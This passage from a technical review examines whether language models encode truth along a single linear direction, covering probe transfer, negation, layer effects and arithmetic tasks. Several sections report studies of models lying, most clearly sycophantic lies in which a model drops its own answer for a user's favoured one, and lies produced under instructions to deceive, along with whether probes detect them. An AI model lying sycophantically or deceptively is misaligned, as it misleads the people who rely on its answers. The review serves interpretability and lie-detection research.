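| Larger than and smaller than | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
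| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

On the translations, wording alone predicts truth no better than guessing, so the probes can't have succeeded by relying on phrases shared by the training and test sets. They must use something the model adds, such as its knowledge of Spanish. They also can't only have tracked how closely the words are associated, because the true statements in the negated translations pair unrelated words, and a probe that tracked association would have got most of them wrong. These comparisons don't show whether the probes track truth or what people commonly believe.

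The failures are harder to interpret. Wording cues learned from one number dataset are misleading on the other, because statements with "larger than ninety" are usually false and those with "smaller than ninety" are usually true. The 13B probe may have learned such cues. The 70B probe can't be relying on them alone, because it would then score close to zero, but its score of 0.55 isn't successful transfer either.

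The wording score of 0.35 on the negated cities comes from memorised pairs. The negated set repeats every city and country with the opposite label, so a classifier that has memorised "Paris" and "France" as a true pair gets the negation wrong. A linear wording classifier, which didn't memorise pairs, scored 0.47. The 13B probe scored well above both, but the 70B probe didn't, so its failure alone doesn't show that the model has separate truth directions for plain and negated statements.

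### Why training on opposites helps

Marks and Tegmark suggest that features such as close association are correlated with truth in plain statements about cities but with falsehood in negated ones, so training on statements together with their opposites cancels these features out.

Suppose activations have one coordinate for truth and one for association, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. True plain statements average (1, 1.2) and false ones (−1, −1.2). True negated statements average (1, −1.2) and false ones (−1, 1.2).

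The mass-mean direction for plain statements is (1, 1.2). Along this direction, the average score of a true negated statement is 1 × 1 − 1.2 × 1.2 = −0.44, so the probe classifies most true negated statements as false. If the training set contains equal numbers of plain and negated statements, the association coordinate averages zero among both true and false statements, and the direction becomes (1, 0).

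| Training statements | Accuracy on plain statements | Accuracy on negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Plain only | 94% | 39% |
| Plain and negated | 84% | 84% |

The probe trained on both kinds loses some accuracy on plain statements, because association was a useful cue there. If truth has strength a and association has strength b, the average score of a true negated statement under the first probe is a² − b². Transfer therefore succeeds only when truth is the stronger feature, even though the truth coordinate works equally well on both kinds of statement. A larger model could do worse on this transfer than a smaller one even if it represents truth at least as clearly.

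The LLaMA-2 results fit this account fairly well. Adding negated cities to the training set helped mainly on negated translations, where association also works against truth. Adding "smaller than" statements improved average accuracy too, even though most of the test sets look nothing like number comparisons. (Bürger and colleagues give a fuller account of negation, which involves a second direction whose sign flips.)

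Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that only capable models have a consistent truth direction. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in each of Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B.

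Any AUROC above 0.5 counts as a success in this trend, which is a low bar. The trend also doesn't show that the weaker models lack a consistent direction. In the example above, the same truth coordinate is present whether the transfer succeeds or fails, so the trend could mean that association becomes weaker relative to truth as models improve.

In their control experiment, probes on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The probes therefore detect something the model learned in training.

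### True statements and correct answers

Much of the evidence against a single truth direction concerns whether the model's own answer to a question is correct. Marks and Tegmark study a different property, whether a statement in the input is true.

A model can give a false answer without encoding that it is false. Suppose a model is asked for the birthplace of a minor poet, lacks the information and outputs a plausible but wrong town. Its activations can't encode that the town is wrong, so a probe that flags the answer must rely on something else, such as signs of uncertainty or the difficulty of the question. There is little reason to expect uncertainty about a poet's birthplace to look the same in the activations as an arithmetic slip.

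Azizian and colleagues studied the correctness of answers on their seven datasets, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with another language model as the judge. Probes for the general-knowledge datasets TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA worked on one another, and the cosine between the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes was above 0.7. Probes for biology questions and for mathematical word problems mostly worked only in their own field. (Difficulty also differs between these tasks, and it may affect the direction too.)

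They also trained probes with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of their nonzero coordinates. This is weak evidence for separate directions, because when several coordinates carry the same information, such a penalty can keep one of them for one dataset and a different one for another, almost arbitrarily.

The results on unseen tasks are better evidence. A probe trained on all the datasets but one accepted an average of 52% of the correct answers and 34% of the wrong ones in the remaining dataset, which is only slightly better than accepting answers at random. A classifier that combined 16 small neural networks did no better than a linear probe.

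A direction learned from statements carries over to some extent to a model's own answers. Bao and colleagues trained probes only on simple statements, then sampled 20 answers from Llama-3.1-8B for each of a set of TriviaQA questions. About 55% of all the answers were correct, compared with 64% of those accepted by one probe, a linear support vector machine. They present this as a success, and the probe does help as a filter, but their figures imply that it accepted 65% of the wrong answers as well as 93% of the correct ones. The test may also be fairly easy, because random sampling produces some wrong answers to which the model assigns a low probability.

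They also tested the probes on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, using one correct and one incorrect answer to each question. Probes trained on simple statements generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself, probably because the MMLU probes overfit. They had about 4,000 training examples in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

Supplying the answers doesn't guarantee that directions align. Armstrong and colleagues compared their correctness directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Across five models, most cosines were below 0.17 and none was above 0.31. Each direction came from a small number of questions, which can lower the cosine, in addition to the usual problems with plain cosines. For example, if the differences between right and wrong answers have a total variance 100 times the squared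 length of their average, two directions from separate samples of 50 questions will have a cosine of only about 0.33, even if both samples come from the same benchmark.

### Changes to the wording

A transfer can also fail because no direction separates the true altered statements from the false ones. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by training new probes on each altered version of a dataset. They added typos and stray punctuation, reordered words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated the statements, and machine-translated them into French and Spanish. They trained more than 2,000 probes on ten models.

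For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AUROC was at least 0.96 on the original text of simple true/false statements. It fell as typos, punctuation and unusual word order made the text less predictable to the model. Translation also lowered it, even though the translated text was no less predictable. Negation did not affect a nonlinear probe trained on negated statements.

The result for negation supports the idea that truth is still represented in negated statements, and that earlier probes failed because they had learned the wrong boundary. The problem with typos and translations is more basic, because if a linear probe trained on the altered text does poorly, a direction learned from other text is unlikely to do much better. These results limit how robust a truth direction can be, but they don't show whether truth has one direction or several.

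Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge is shallow and depends on a superficial resemblance to their training data. That may be true, but the changes could also destroy information, since a typo can turn one name into another and machine translation makes mistakes. *How High Is 0.6?* describes a clear case of this in small transformers trained on a statistical task. When the data changed, the share of variance that a probe could explain fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the highest share that could be explained from the input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The model was recovering about the same proportion of the available information as before, although the lower probe score looked like a sign of a worse representation.

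Haller and colleagues checked whether separability declines because the model doesn't know the answers. They repeated the MMLU analysis using only the questions that the model answers correctly in their original form, and separability fell about as quickly. Lack of knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain the decline, but the altered versions may still have been harder for the model to understand.

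### Training on many datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, suspected that probes fail to transfer because they learn the quirks of a single dataset. An LR probe trained on TruthfulQA in Llama-2-7B-chat was 82% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets. They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight, which cover three other kinds. The LR probe's average accuracy rose to 69%, and a mass-mean probe averaged 70%. In Mistral-7B, the mass-mean probe averaged 77%.

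The variety of the training data mattered more than the amount. Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, while 10 examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

An extension of the earlier example suggests why. Suppose every dataset shares a truth coordinate of strength 1 and also has its own coordinate of strength 1.2, which is noise in all the other datasets. Training on more statements from the same dataset doesn't help the direction transfer, because that dataset's own coordinate does predict truth there. Adding other datasets reduces that coordinate's relative weight in the learned direction.

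| Number of training datasets | Accuracy on a new dataset |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74% |
| 6 | 82% |
| 40 | 84% |

Without the shared coordinate, accuracy on a new dataset would stay at 50% however many datasets the probe was trained on. An average of 70% on unseen kinds of task is therefore good evidence that the datasets share something, but it is less clear that this is truth. For example, GPT-4 wrote the false answers for some of the datasets, so a probe could partly be detecting the style of machine-written answers. A wording classifier like those in *How High Is 0.6?* would help check this.

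The improvement over simpler methods is also moderate. When Liu and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-chat directly whether each answer was correct, it was right 65% of the time. Their "hyperplane" takes as input the outputs of selected attention heads (components that move information between tokens) from several layers, so it isn't a truth direction in the sense used so far. Probes on the residual stream were at least 3 percentage points less accurate.

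### Lies that truth probes miss

Ying and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the successes with the failures. They propose that a model has some directions that work for nearly every kind of truth, others that work for only one, and others in between. To test this, they built datasets for five types of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
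- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, with judgements about whether a described action is wrong

In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these types worked well on the other four. These types cover a broader range than Marks and Tegmark's, and the model even represents truth within a story similarly to truth about the world.

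The same probes failed on two kinds of lie. To test sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues first recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice science and mathematics questions. They then asked again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. They counted a response as a lie when the model gave up its original answer for the user's. The honest counterpart has the same question and biography, but the user favours the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't separate them by detecting agreement.

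Truth probes had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these pairs, where the label depends on the model's earlier answer and not on the facts. The results were similar when the researchers kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly. In that version, every honest answer is true and every sycophantic one is false, so a general direction for factual truth should have separated them.

The other kind of lie, called expectation-inverted, starts with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then counts as a lie because it goes against what the user expects. A direction that tracked factual truth would therefore be wrong nearly every time and have an AUROC close to 0. The measured AUROC was again about 0.55, so under this instruction the probes tracked neither the facts nor the user's expectations.

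In the reverse test, a probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary types of truth. Reversing the probe's sign would raise this to about 0.72. So the probe picked up part of the ordinary truth direction, but with the opposite sign, as expected from how the labels were defined.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets, including both kinds of lie. It did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single dataset.

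### Does failed transfer rule out a shared direction?

Ying and colleagues argue that a probe's failure to transfer doesn't rule out a shared direction, because one may exist without the probe finding it. The negation example shows that they are right. A probe trained on plain statements classifies only 39% of the negated ones correctly, even though the direction (1, 0) classifies 84% of both kinds correctly. Yoo and Skapars found a real case in their work on deception probes, where they had to restrict the components a probe could use before they found a direction that worked on two datasets.

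But a successful joint probe doesn't prove that the datasets share a feature. Suppose there are seven kinds of statement, and truth shifts a different coordinate in each by 1 or −1. All seven coordinates have noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. A probe trained on one kind is almost perfect on that kind and no better than guessing on the others. A joint probe that adds up the seven directions is right about 90% of the time on every kind, even though the directions are unrelated.

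Azizian and colleagues also found that a probe trained on all seven of their datasets did only slightly worse on each than a probe trained on that dataset alone. Adding up the weights of the seven separate probes worked about as well. They take this as evidence that the directions are nearly orthogonal. But the result at least conflicts with their conclusion that the different "geometries of truth" are irreconcilable, since a single direction works fairly well on all seven tasks.

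Testing a probe on a kind of statement left out of its training shows whether it has learned a shared feature or a sum of unrelated ones. A probe trained on six kinds would do no better than guessing on the seventh if the features were unrelated, but would reach 82% accuracy if the kinds shared a truth coordinate as strong as the one in the example for Liu and colleagues' results. By this test, Liu and colleagues' datasets have a substantial common component, while the correctness of a model's own answers seems to have only a weak one.

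Azizian and colleagues also ran a more lenient test, in which they built a probe for each task by combining the directions from the other six and used the task's own labels to choose the best combination. These probes still did worse than probes trained on the task without that restriction. This makes a strong shared component less likely, because if the contamination in the six directions differed from task to task, combining them would average much of it out. It doesn't rule out a shared direction, because all six could be contaminated in similar ways, and then their combinations might not include a clean version.

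Ying and colleagues have good evidence that the five ordinary types of truth share a component, because a probe trained on one type works on the others. The evidence is much weaker for the two kinds of lie, because the joint probe succeeded only after training on examples of both. They suggest that their general directions may be combinations of more specific ones, which could explain why adding a general direction to the activations failed to make the model favour correct answers.

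The expectation-inverted data also show that the joint probe can't be a detector of factual truth. To do well on all the datasets, it must classify a true statement as honest in an ordinary conversation and as a lie after the instruction to be dishonest. It might be tracking whether a statement fits what is expected in the conversation, or adding separate signals for different situations. Either way, its success doesn't establish that there is a single truth direction.

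## Is truth held in one direction or in several?

A single direction is often enough to separate true statements from false ones, but many other directions may also work. Erasing truth from several kinds of statement can require removing more than one direction. Researchers have reported one truth direction, two, or many, mostly because they count different things. Negated statements are the simplest case in which the counts differ.

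### A second direction for negated statements

In *Truth is universal*, Bürger and colleagues model a statement's activation as

h = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

plus noise. The vector μ is the average activation of the statement's dataset, which covers one topic and contains either only affirmative or only negated statements. The number τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction is t_G, and the polarity-sensitive direction is t_P. Neither vector has a fixed length here.

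| Statement | τ | p | Sign along t_G | Sign along t_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | + | + |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | 1 | − | − |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | − | + |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −1 | + | − |

The sign along t_G depends on whether the whole statement is true, and the sign along t_P on whether it would be true without the word "not". In sentences this simple, t_P is hard to distinguish from the "close association" that Marks and Tegmark worried about, because Paris and France are closely associated in both the first and the third sentence.

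The model explains why probes trained on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones. A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P. After subtracting μ, a negated statement has the activation τ(t_G − t_P), so its score is

τ (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

The cross terms cancel regardless of the angle between the two vectors. As in the earlier example with truth and association, the probe therefore works on negated statements only if t_G is longer than t_P.

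With a whitened mass-mean probe, the lengths of t_G and t_P matter only relative to the noise, because the score for a negated statement becomes τ(t_GᵀΣ⁻¹t_G − t_PᵀΣ⁻¹t_P). Suppose t_G is (1, 0), t_P is (0, 1.2), and the noise is independent, with standard deviation 1 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second. After training on affirmative statements, the mass-mean probe classifies 43% of negated statements correctly and the whitened probe 71%. Two researchers using the same model and statements could disagree about whether truth transfers to negation if they chose different probes.

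The direction CCS finds also depends on the choice of contrast pairs. A statement and its negation have opposite values of τ but the same value of τp, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels t_P and leaves 2τt_G. CCS should therefore come close to the general direction when its pairs are negations, as they were in Marks and Tegmark's version for cities. A true and a false completion of the same affirmative sentence, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", differ by 2(t_G + t_P), so these pairs should give a direction that does worse on negated statements.

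### Testing the general direction on lies

Bürger and colleagues turned the model into a classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). They trained it on simple statements about six topics, in affirmative and negated form, according to *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025), which reused the data. The procedure has five steps:

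1. Subtract the average activation of each dataset from the activations in that dataset.
2. Find the t_G and t_P that minimise the total squared distance between the centred activations and τt_G + τpt_P.
3. Train a logistic regression probe to distinguish affirmative statements from negated ones. This gives a third direction, which detects the negation itself.
4. Project each activation onto t_G and onto this third direction.
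5. Fit a logistic regression to the two resulting numbers.

The classifier doesn't use t_P. The third direction only shifts the threshold for negated statements, which is useful because a new statement has no dataset average to subtract.

If the four combinations of truth and polarity are equally common, the second step has a simple solution. With Δ_A as the difference between the class means for affirmative statements and Δ_N as that for negated ones,

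t_G = (Δ_A + Δ_N)/4 and t_P = (Δ_A − Δ_N)/4.

So t_G has the same direction as a mass-mean probe trained on affirmative and negated statements together. This would explain why Bao and colleagues found that TTPD's outputs and calibration resembled those of their mass-mean probe.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the name TTPD for a different direction. Its version predicts the labels from the activations, whereas the original predicts the activations from the labels. The resulting truth direction is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X holds the centred activations and y the truth labels. This is a whitened direction, or a filter in Sadeghi and Becker's terms, while the original t_G is a pattern. The two directions can differ greatly even when computed from the same data.

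The final version of *Truth is universal* covers Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. For the hardest test, Bürger and colleagues used 52 scenarios from Pacchiardi and colleagues, in which the context leads the model to reply honestly or to lie. They had trained TTPD only on simple statements. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct generated the replies, and Bürger sorted them by hand into honest replies and lies.

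The final paper reports 94% accuracy for TTPD on these scenarios, and the *Truth is universal* conference slides give 93.8 ± 1.5%. The authors' July 2024 summary gives 95 ± 2%, compared with 79 ± 8% for logistic regression and 73 ± 12% for CCS. An older abstract on the conference website gives 82% for TTPD. The difference between 94% and 95% is negligible, but the change from 82% suggests that the result depended on details of the method or the test.

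TTPD's lead of about 15 points over logistic regression is substantial, but it may not be due to the two-dimensional model. TTPD also relies on class means and fits only a few numbers in its last step, which makes it less prone to overfitting. Isolating the benefit of modelling polarity would require comparing TTPD with a mass-mean probe trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements.

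Later work supports the existence of a general direction more directly. In *Social Priors*, the direction fitted to Qwen3-32B had an AUROC of 1.0 within affirmative and negated statements separately. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reproduced t_G in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and found an AUROC of 0.98 on activations recorded under instructions to deceive. It used t_G rather than logistic regression for its main analysis because the features with the largest regression weights changed a lot with the regularisation. Schouten and Bloem also found truth and polarity in a shared subspace when they extended their eigenvector version of CCS to more than one feature.

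None of this shows that t_G is a basic feature of the model. A reader of the 2024 summary asked whether it might be a combination of several other features, which might not occur together in new kinds of text. Bürger replied that he could not rule this out. He said t_G had worked on new topics, new types of statement, the lying scenarios and different final punctuation, but agreed that it needed many more tests.

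### One axis in small models

Vicidomini (2026) found a much stronger reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where a single axis learned from affirmative facts had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The axis still separates true from false negated statements well, since flipping its sign would raise the second figure to 0.921. If the noise is normal and equally large for both kinds of statement, the two figures imply that t_P contributes about five times as much to the score as t_G.

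He also recovered the polarity direction that Bürger's supervised method finds, with a cosine of 0.959, by a singular value decomposition of pair differences that used no polarity labels. The model of activations suggests how this can work. If half of the true-minus-false pairs are affirmative and half are negated, the differences d are 2(t_G + t_P) and 2(t_G − t_P). Adding up d dᵀ over all pairs gives a multiple of

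t_G t_Gᵀ + t_P t_Pᵀ,

because the cross terms cancel again. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, they are the two singular vectors, and the longer one comes first. In a model where t_P dominates, the strongest "truth" contrast in mixed data would thus be the one that reverses under negation.

Vicidomini nevertheless argues that truth is one-dimensional for facts the model knows. He looked for additional structure in seven ways, including further singular directions and changes across layers, and the extra information improved AUROC by at most about 0.02. This result is compatible with the model of Bürger and colleagues, in which true and false statements also separate along one line, t_G + t_P, when all the statements are affirmative.

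He then compared the single axis with a fully trained probe. On well-known facts, the axis did about as well as the probe. CounterFact is a set of factual prompts, of which the model completed only 32% correctly. There, the probe's AUROC was 0.854 and the axis's was 0.792, a gap of 0.062. On a mixture of datasets, the gap was 0.203. Vicidomini interprets these results to mean that truth spreads over more directions when the model knows less, and that the gap widens further when one axis has to cover several kinds of truth.

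However, the gap is a poor measure of dimension, because a linear probe also scores statements along one direction, even if that direction has thousands of nonzero coordinates. The gap may arise simply because a trained probe cancels noise that remains in scores along Vicidomini's axis, as in the earlier example of two long clouds.

The link between the gap and knowledge is also less regular than he suggests. He reports that within each model family, the gap shrinks as the share of known facts rises. But between his two Granite models, that share rises from 26% to 34% and the gap grows slightly, from 0.144 to 0.150. The two Gemma models have similar shares (36% and 34%) but gaps of 0.098 and 0.007. The study has a single author and covers 14 models with at most about 3 billion parameters, and its comparison across models uses 250 pairs, so it is best read as showing how complete the reversal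 can be in small models.

Larger models may depend less on polarity. Bao and colleagues found that the affirmative direction and the general one become more consistent as models become more capable. In Bürger's model, this means t_P becomes shorter relative to t_G. If the two are perpendicular, the cosine between the affirmative direction and t_G is 0.45 when t_P is twice as long as t_G and 0.89 when it is half as long. The trend isn't uniform, since Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred less well to negated statements about cities in the 70B model than in the 13B model.

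### Separating general from specific directions

Affirmative and negated statements share one direction and differ along another. Ying and colleagues looked for a similar arrangement across their five types of truth, two kinds of lie and several existing tests of honesty in Llama-3.3-70B. They used a procedure called Stratified INLP, which is based on the repeated projection in *Null It Out*:

1. Train a probe on all domains together, remove its direction from the activations, and train a new probe on what is left. Several rounds of this give perpendicular directions that are shared by all domains.
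2. Repeat the process for smaller groups of domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth, to remove directions that only some domains share.
3. Train probes on each domain separately, using only what remains.

The first shared direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test about insider trading, and the next few also did well across the domains. Most directions from the last step were accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others. An ordinary probe trained on one domain mixes shared and specific directions, so it doesn't show this difference.

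The researchers decided when to stop looking, so the number of directions found this way isn't an estimate of how many the model has. The main text describes 14 shared directions (5 for all domains, then 3 and 6 for smaller groups), while the appendix lists 22. Removing a probe's direction can also leave much of the difference between the class means, as it did in recursive CCS, so later probes may partly reuse the same information. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not ideal for erasing a concept, but they cared more about finding many accurate directions than about erasing it completely.

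Their data also contain a possible shortcut. They created false statements by asking a language model to alter true ones, and one suggested method was to add "not" or "no". Negation is therefore a clue to falsehood in several of the domains, and some of the shared directions may partly detect negation.

In their second experiment, they erased one type of truth at a time with LEACE, which equalises class means, then retrained probes on each domain and tested them on all the others. Probes fell to chance on the erased type, but probes trained directly on the other types still separated true from false almost perfectly. Transfer between domains became uneven, with some probes still working on certain domains but failing on others.

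The types therefore don't all use exactly the same direction, but their directions could still be close together. Suppose two types have mean differences at an angle of 20 degrees, with equal noise in all directions. Removing the first type's mean difference leaves the second with sin 20° = 34% of its own. If the second type's class means were 10 standard deviations apart, they are still 3.4 apart, and the AUROC is 0.99. The uneven transfer is better evidence that different pairs of domains share different components.

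Ying and colleagues then estimated how widely the components are shared across domains. They assigned a "capacity" to each possible group of domains and looked for the smallest total capacity that would reproduce the transfer results before and after erasure. Groups of three to six domains received the largest capacities, while little went to a direction shared by all domains or specific to one.

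This estimate is less certain than the experiments behind it. The calculation assumes that a probe relies on each component as much after the erasure as before, but the researchers retrained the probes. If a probe is perfect in its own domain both before and after another type is erased, this assumption implies that it never used anything shared with that type. Yet the same probe transferred well to that type before the erasure. The calculation can't fit both results, so the groups of three to six may partly reflect a compromise between them.

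Their steering experiment in Llama-3.1-8B gives a more specific reason to distinguish the directions. It measured how strongly the model preferred correct answers over wrong ones. Effective domain-specific directions mostly lowered the probability of the wrong answer, while the general direction raised the probability of both answers, but raised the wrong one more. The sycophancy-specific direction reduced the preference for correct answers even more than the general direction did, which suggests that the general direction performed badly partly because its training data included sycophantic lies.

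### Three meanings of dimension

One way to count truth directions is to count the perpendicular directions that each predict truth when used alone. This number can be very large, because many directions can carry copies of the same signal. Recursive CCS and Stratified INLP both count directions this way.

Interventions can also yield several directions. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) found sets of perpendicular directions that each change how models judge the truth of a statement. The "cone" consists of all combinations of these directions with non-negative weights. But several steering directions don't require several mechanisms. If the model's verdict depends on g · h, where h is its activation and g is a single vector, any shift v with g · v > 0 pushes the verdict towards "true", and many perpendicular shifts can meet that condition.

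Another way to count directions is by how many are needed to predict truth. A linear probe always needs only one, because its score is a single dot product, but the same direction may not work on every kind of statement. In Bürger's model it does, because any direction perpendicular to t_P that has a positive dot product with t_G classifies affirmative and negated statements equally well.

A second direction can still improve accuracy if the classifier is given the statement's polarity. In the earlier example with truth and association, one direction classified 84% of statements of each polarity correctly. Using a separate direction for each polarity raises this to 94%, because association then helps classification instead of interfering with it. More than one direction may also be necessary when there are more than two classes. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* found that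 the directions for "true" and "false" are not exact opposites, whereas an ordinary two-class probe makes them opposites by construction.

The third count is the number of directions that must be removed to stop linear probes from detecting truth. A single pooled dataset requires removing only one, the difference between the class means. In a balanced mixture of affirmative and negated statements, that direction is t_G. After it is removed, true affirmative statements still separate from false ones along t_P, and so do negated statements, with the opposite sign. Erasing truth within both kinds of statement therefore takes two removals if t_G and t_P are both nonzero and not parallel.

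With more dataset families, the number of directions that must be removed equals the number of independent directions among the families' mean differences. In the earlier example of seven kinds of statement with unrelated truth features, one direction was enough for a fairly accurate joint probe, but erasing truth from every kind would mean removing seven.

| Result | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
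| Recursive CCS | 20 | Perpendicular directions that each predict truth |
| Ying and colleagues, all domains | 5 | Perpendicular directions that each predict truth across domains |
| Vicidomini, affirmative facts | 1 | Directions needed to predict truth |
| Bürger and colleagues, t_G | 1 | Directions needed to predict truth with and without negation |
| Bürger and colleagues, t_G and t_P | 2 | Directions to remove so that neither polarity is separable |
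| Removing the overall mean difference | 1 | Directions to remove from one pooled dataset |

The first number in the table depends on when the researchers stopped, and the third kind of count depends on which statements they included. Adding a new kind of statement can increase the number of removals but can't reduce it. In Bürger's model, a dataset without negation would need only one removal, even if t_P were longer than t_G.

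## Does the direction change with the layer, the prompt or the difficulty of the task?

The direction changes with all three, sometimes enough to reverse a probe's classifications. The cause is less clear. A model might represent several concepts that resemble truth, or it might not have finished computing the answer at the point where researchers read its activations. It might also encode the same information in different coordinates at different layers.

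Much of the evidence comes from Poulis and colleagues, who trained LR probes at every layer of two Llama and two Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their nine tasks require progressively more steps. The last column of the table gives the share of the activations' variance that lies along the probe's direction at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their main model.

| Task | Example | Variance along the probe |
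|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Paris is in France." | 17.0% |
| Negated cities | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | 13.6% |
| City conjunctions | Two statements about cities joined by "and" | 29.3% |
| Two-city counting | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | 3.3% |
| Five-city counting | The same with five cities | 1.1% |
| Double counting | The same with six cities and two countries | 1.1% |
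| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

### Early and late layers

In the main model, a probe trained on plain city statements separates true ones from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probe has an AUROC close to 0 on negated city statements. In the middle layers, it works well on both.

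The balance between the two directions in Bürger and colleagues' model shifts in the same way. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explains about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 they explain about 33% each, and by layer 16 the general direction explains more.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity. That can't be quite right, because none of the plain statements contains "not", so polarity can't separate the true ones from the false ones. More likely, the early layers encode whether the city and the country belong together, and the model combines this with the "not" only in later layers, which would explain the early reversal.

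Bürger and colleagues worked at layer 12, where the two directions are equally strong. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional subspace as a transitional stage. A study of layer 8 would have found a direction that reverses under negation, and a study of layer 20 one that doesn't. Differences between models may also come from the choice of layer, which may partly explain why Marks and Tegmark's probes failed on negated statements about cities in the 70B model.

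Researchers often pick the layer where the gap between the class means is largest relative to the spread within each class. With plain statements, both directions contribute to that gap, so the polarity-sensitive direction may dominate at the chosen layer. The best layer by this criterion also differs from task to task.

A classifier can also use the changes in activations from layer to layer instead of the activations at one layer. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) compared this with giving the same kind of network the raw activations from all layers. The network that used changes transferred much better after training on one question-answering dataset, but slightly worse after training on another.

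### Could the coordinates simply rotate?

For the simple city tasks, probes from early layers point in different directions, while those from late layers resemble each other. A change in angle doesn't necessarily mean a change in content. Suppose a later layer holds the activation Rh, where h is the earlier activation and R is a rotation. A mass-mean direction w then becomes Rw, and the score is

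(Rw) · (Rh) = w · h.

Probes from the two layers could be perpendicular and still give every statement the same score.

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) fitted a rotation to the activations of small, 12-layer language models without using concept labels. The rotation predicted how concept directions move from one layer to the next with an R² of 0.93.

The directions for other concepts also change between layers. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, computed mean-difference directions for 17 concepts in 29 models. The average cosine between a concept's directions at the start and end of the layers in which it takes shape was 0.285, compared with 0.970 for estimation noise alone. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) also found an early and a late family of probes for a model's preferences, and the two were nearly orthogonal.

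But a rotation can't explain the results on negated cities, because it leaves every score unchanged. A probe that gets negated statements backwards before the rotation would still do so afterwards. Transfer to negated statements is reversed in earlier layers and succeeds in later ones, so the later layers must add or remove information.

### Counting and arithmetic

Truth becomes separable later in the network for harder tasks. Probes for the first four tasks in the table are almost perfect in early to middle layers, but probes for longer lists and arithmetic improve only in later layers. Two-city counting is one of the easy tasks, probably because the model can check each city separately without counting. Adding a third city lowers the AUROC from about 1.0 to nearly the level of the five-city task.

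At layer 25, a probe trained on two-city counting scores only 0.57 on five-city counting, while a probe trained on the five-city task scores 0.82. A usable direction for the five-city task therefore exists, but training on two-city counting doesn't find it. The problem is more basic in multi-step arithmetic, where true and false equations overlap heavily even along the direction fitted to them. All four models showed this pattern of difficulty.

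The probes may have failed to transfer to five-city counting because the models couldn't do the harder tasks. Poulis and colleagues argue against this because truth is decodable there, but an AUROC of 0.82 doesn't require exact counting. The five-city probe may partly detect obvious mismatches. A rough estimate is enough to reject "exactly 5" when only one city is in Germany, though not "exactly 2" when three are. The study didn't examine the models' own answers to see whether they could do these tasks. The harder statements are also longer, which could affect the probes.

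In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) tested the effect of an extra step more directly. He gave versions of Gemma-2-9B a secret bit (0 or 1), either stated in the prompt or implied by a comparison. For an implied bit, the prompt might give the lengths of two queues and set the bit to 1 if the first is shorter. A probe could read the stated bit by layer 4, but on the implied bit it was at chance through layer 16 before rising to an AUROC of 1.00.

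The delay fits with unfinished computation, but the direction can still differ once the computation is complete. In one version of the model, probes trained on implied bits reached an AUROC of 1.00 by layer 24, but directions learned from stated bits scored as low as 0.28 on implied bits.

### Asking for a verdict

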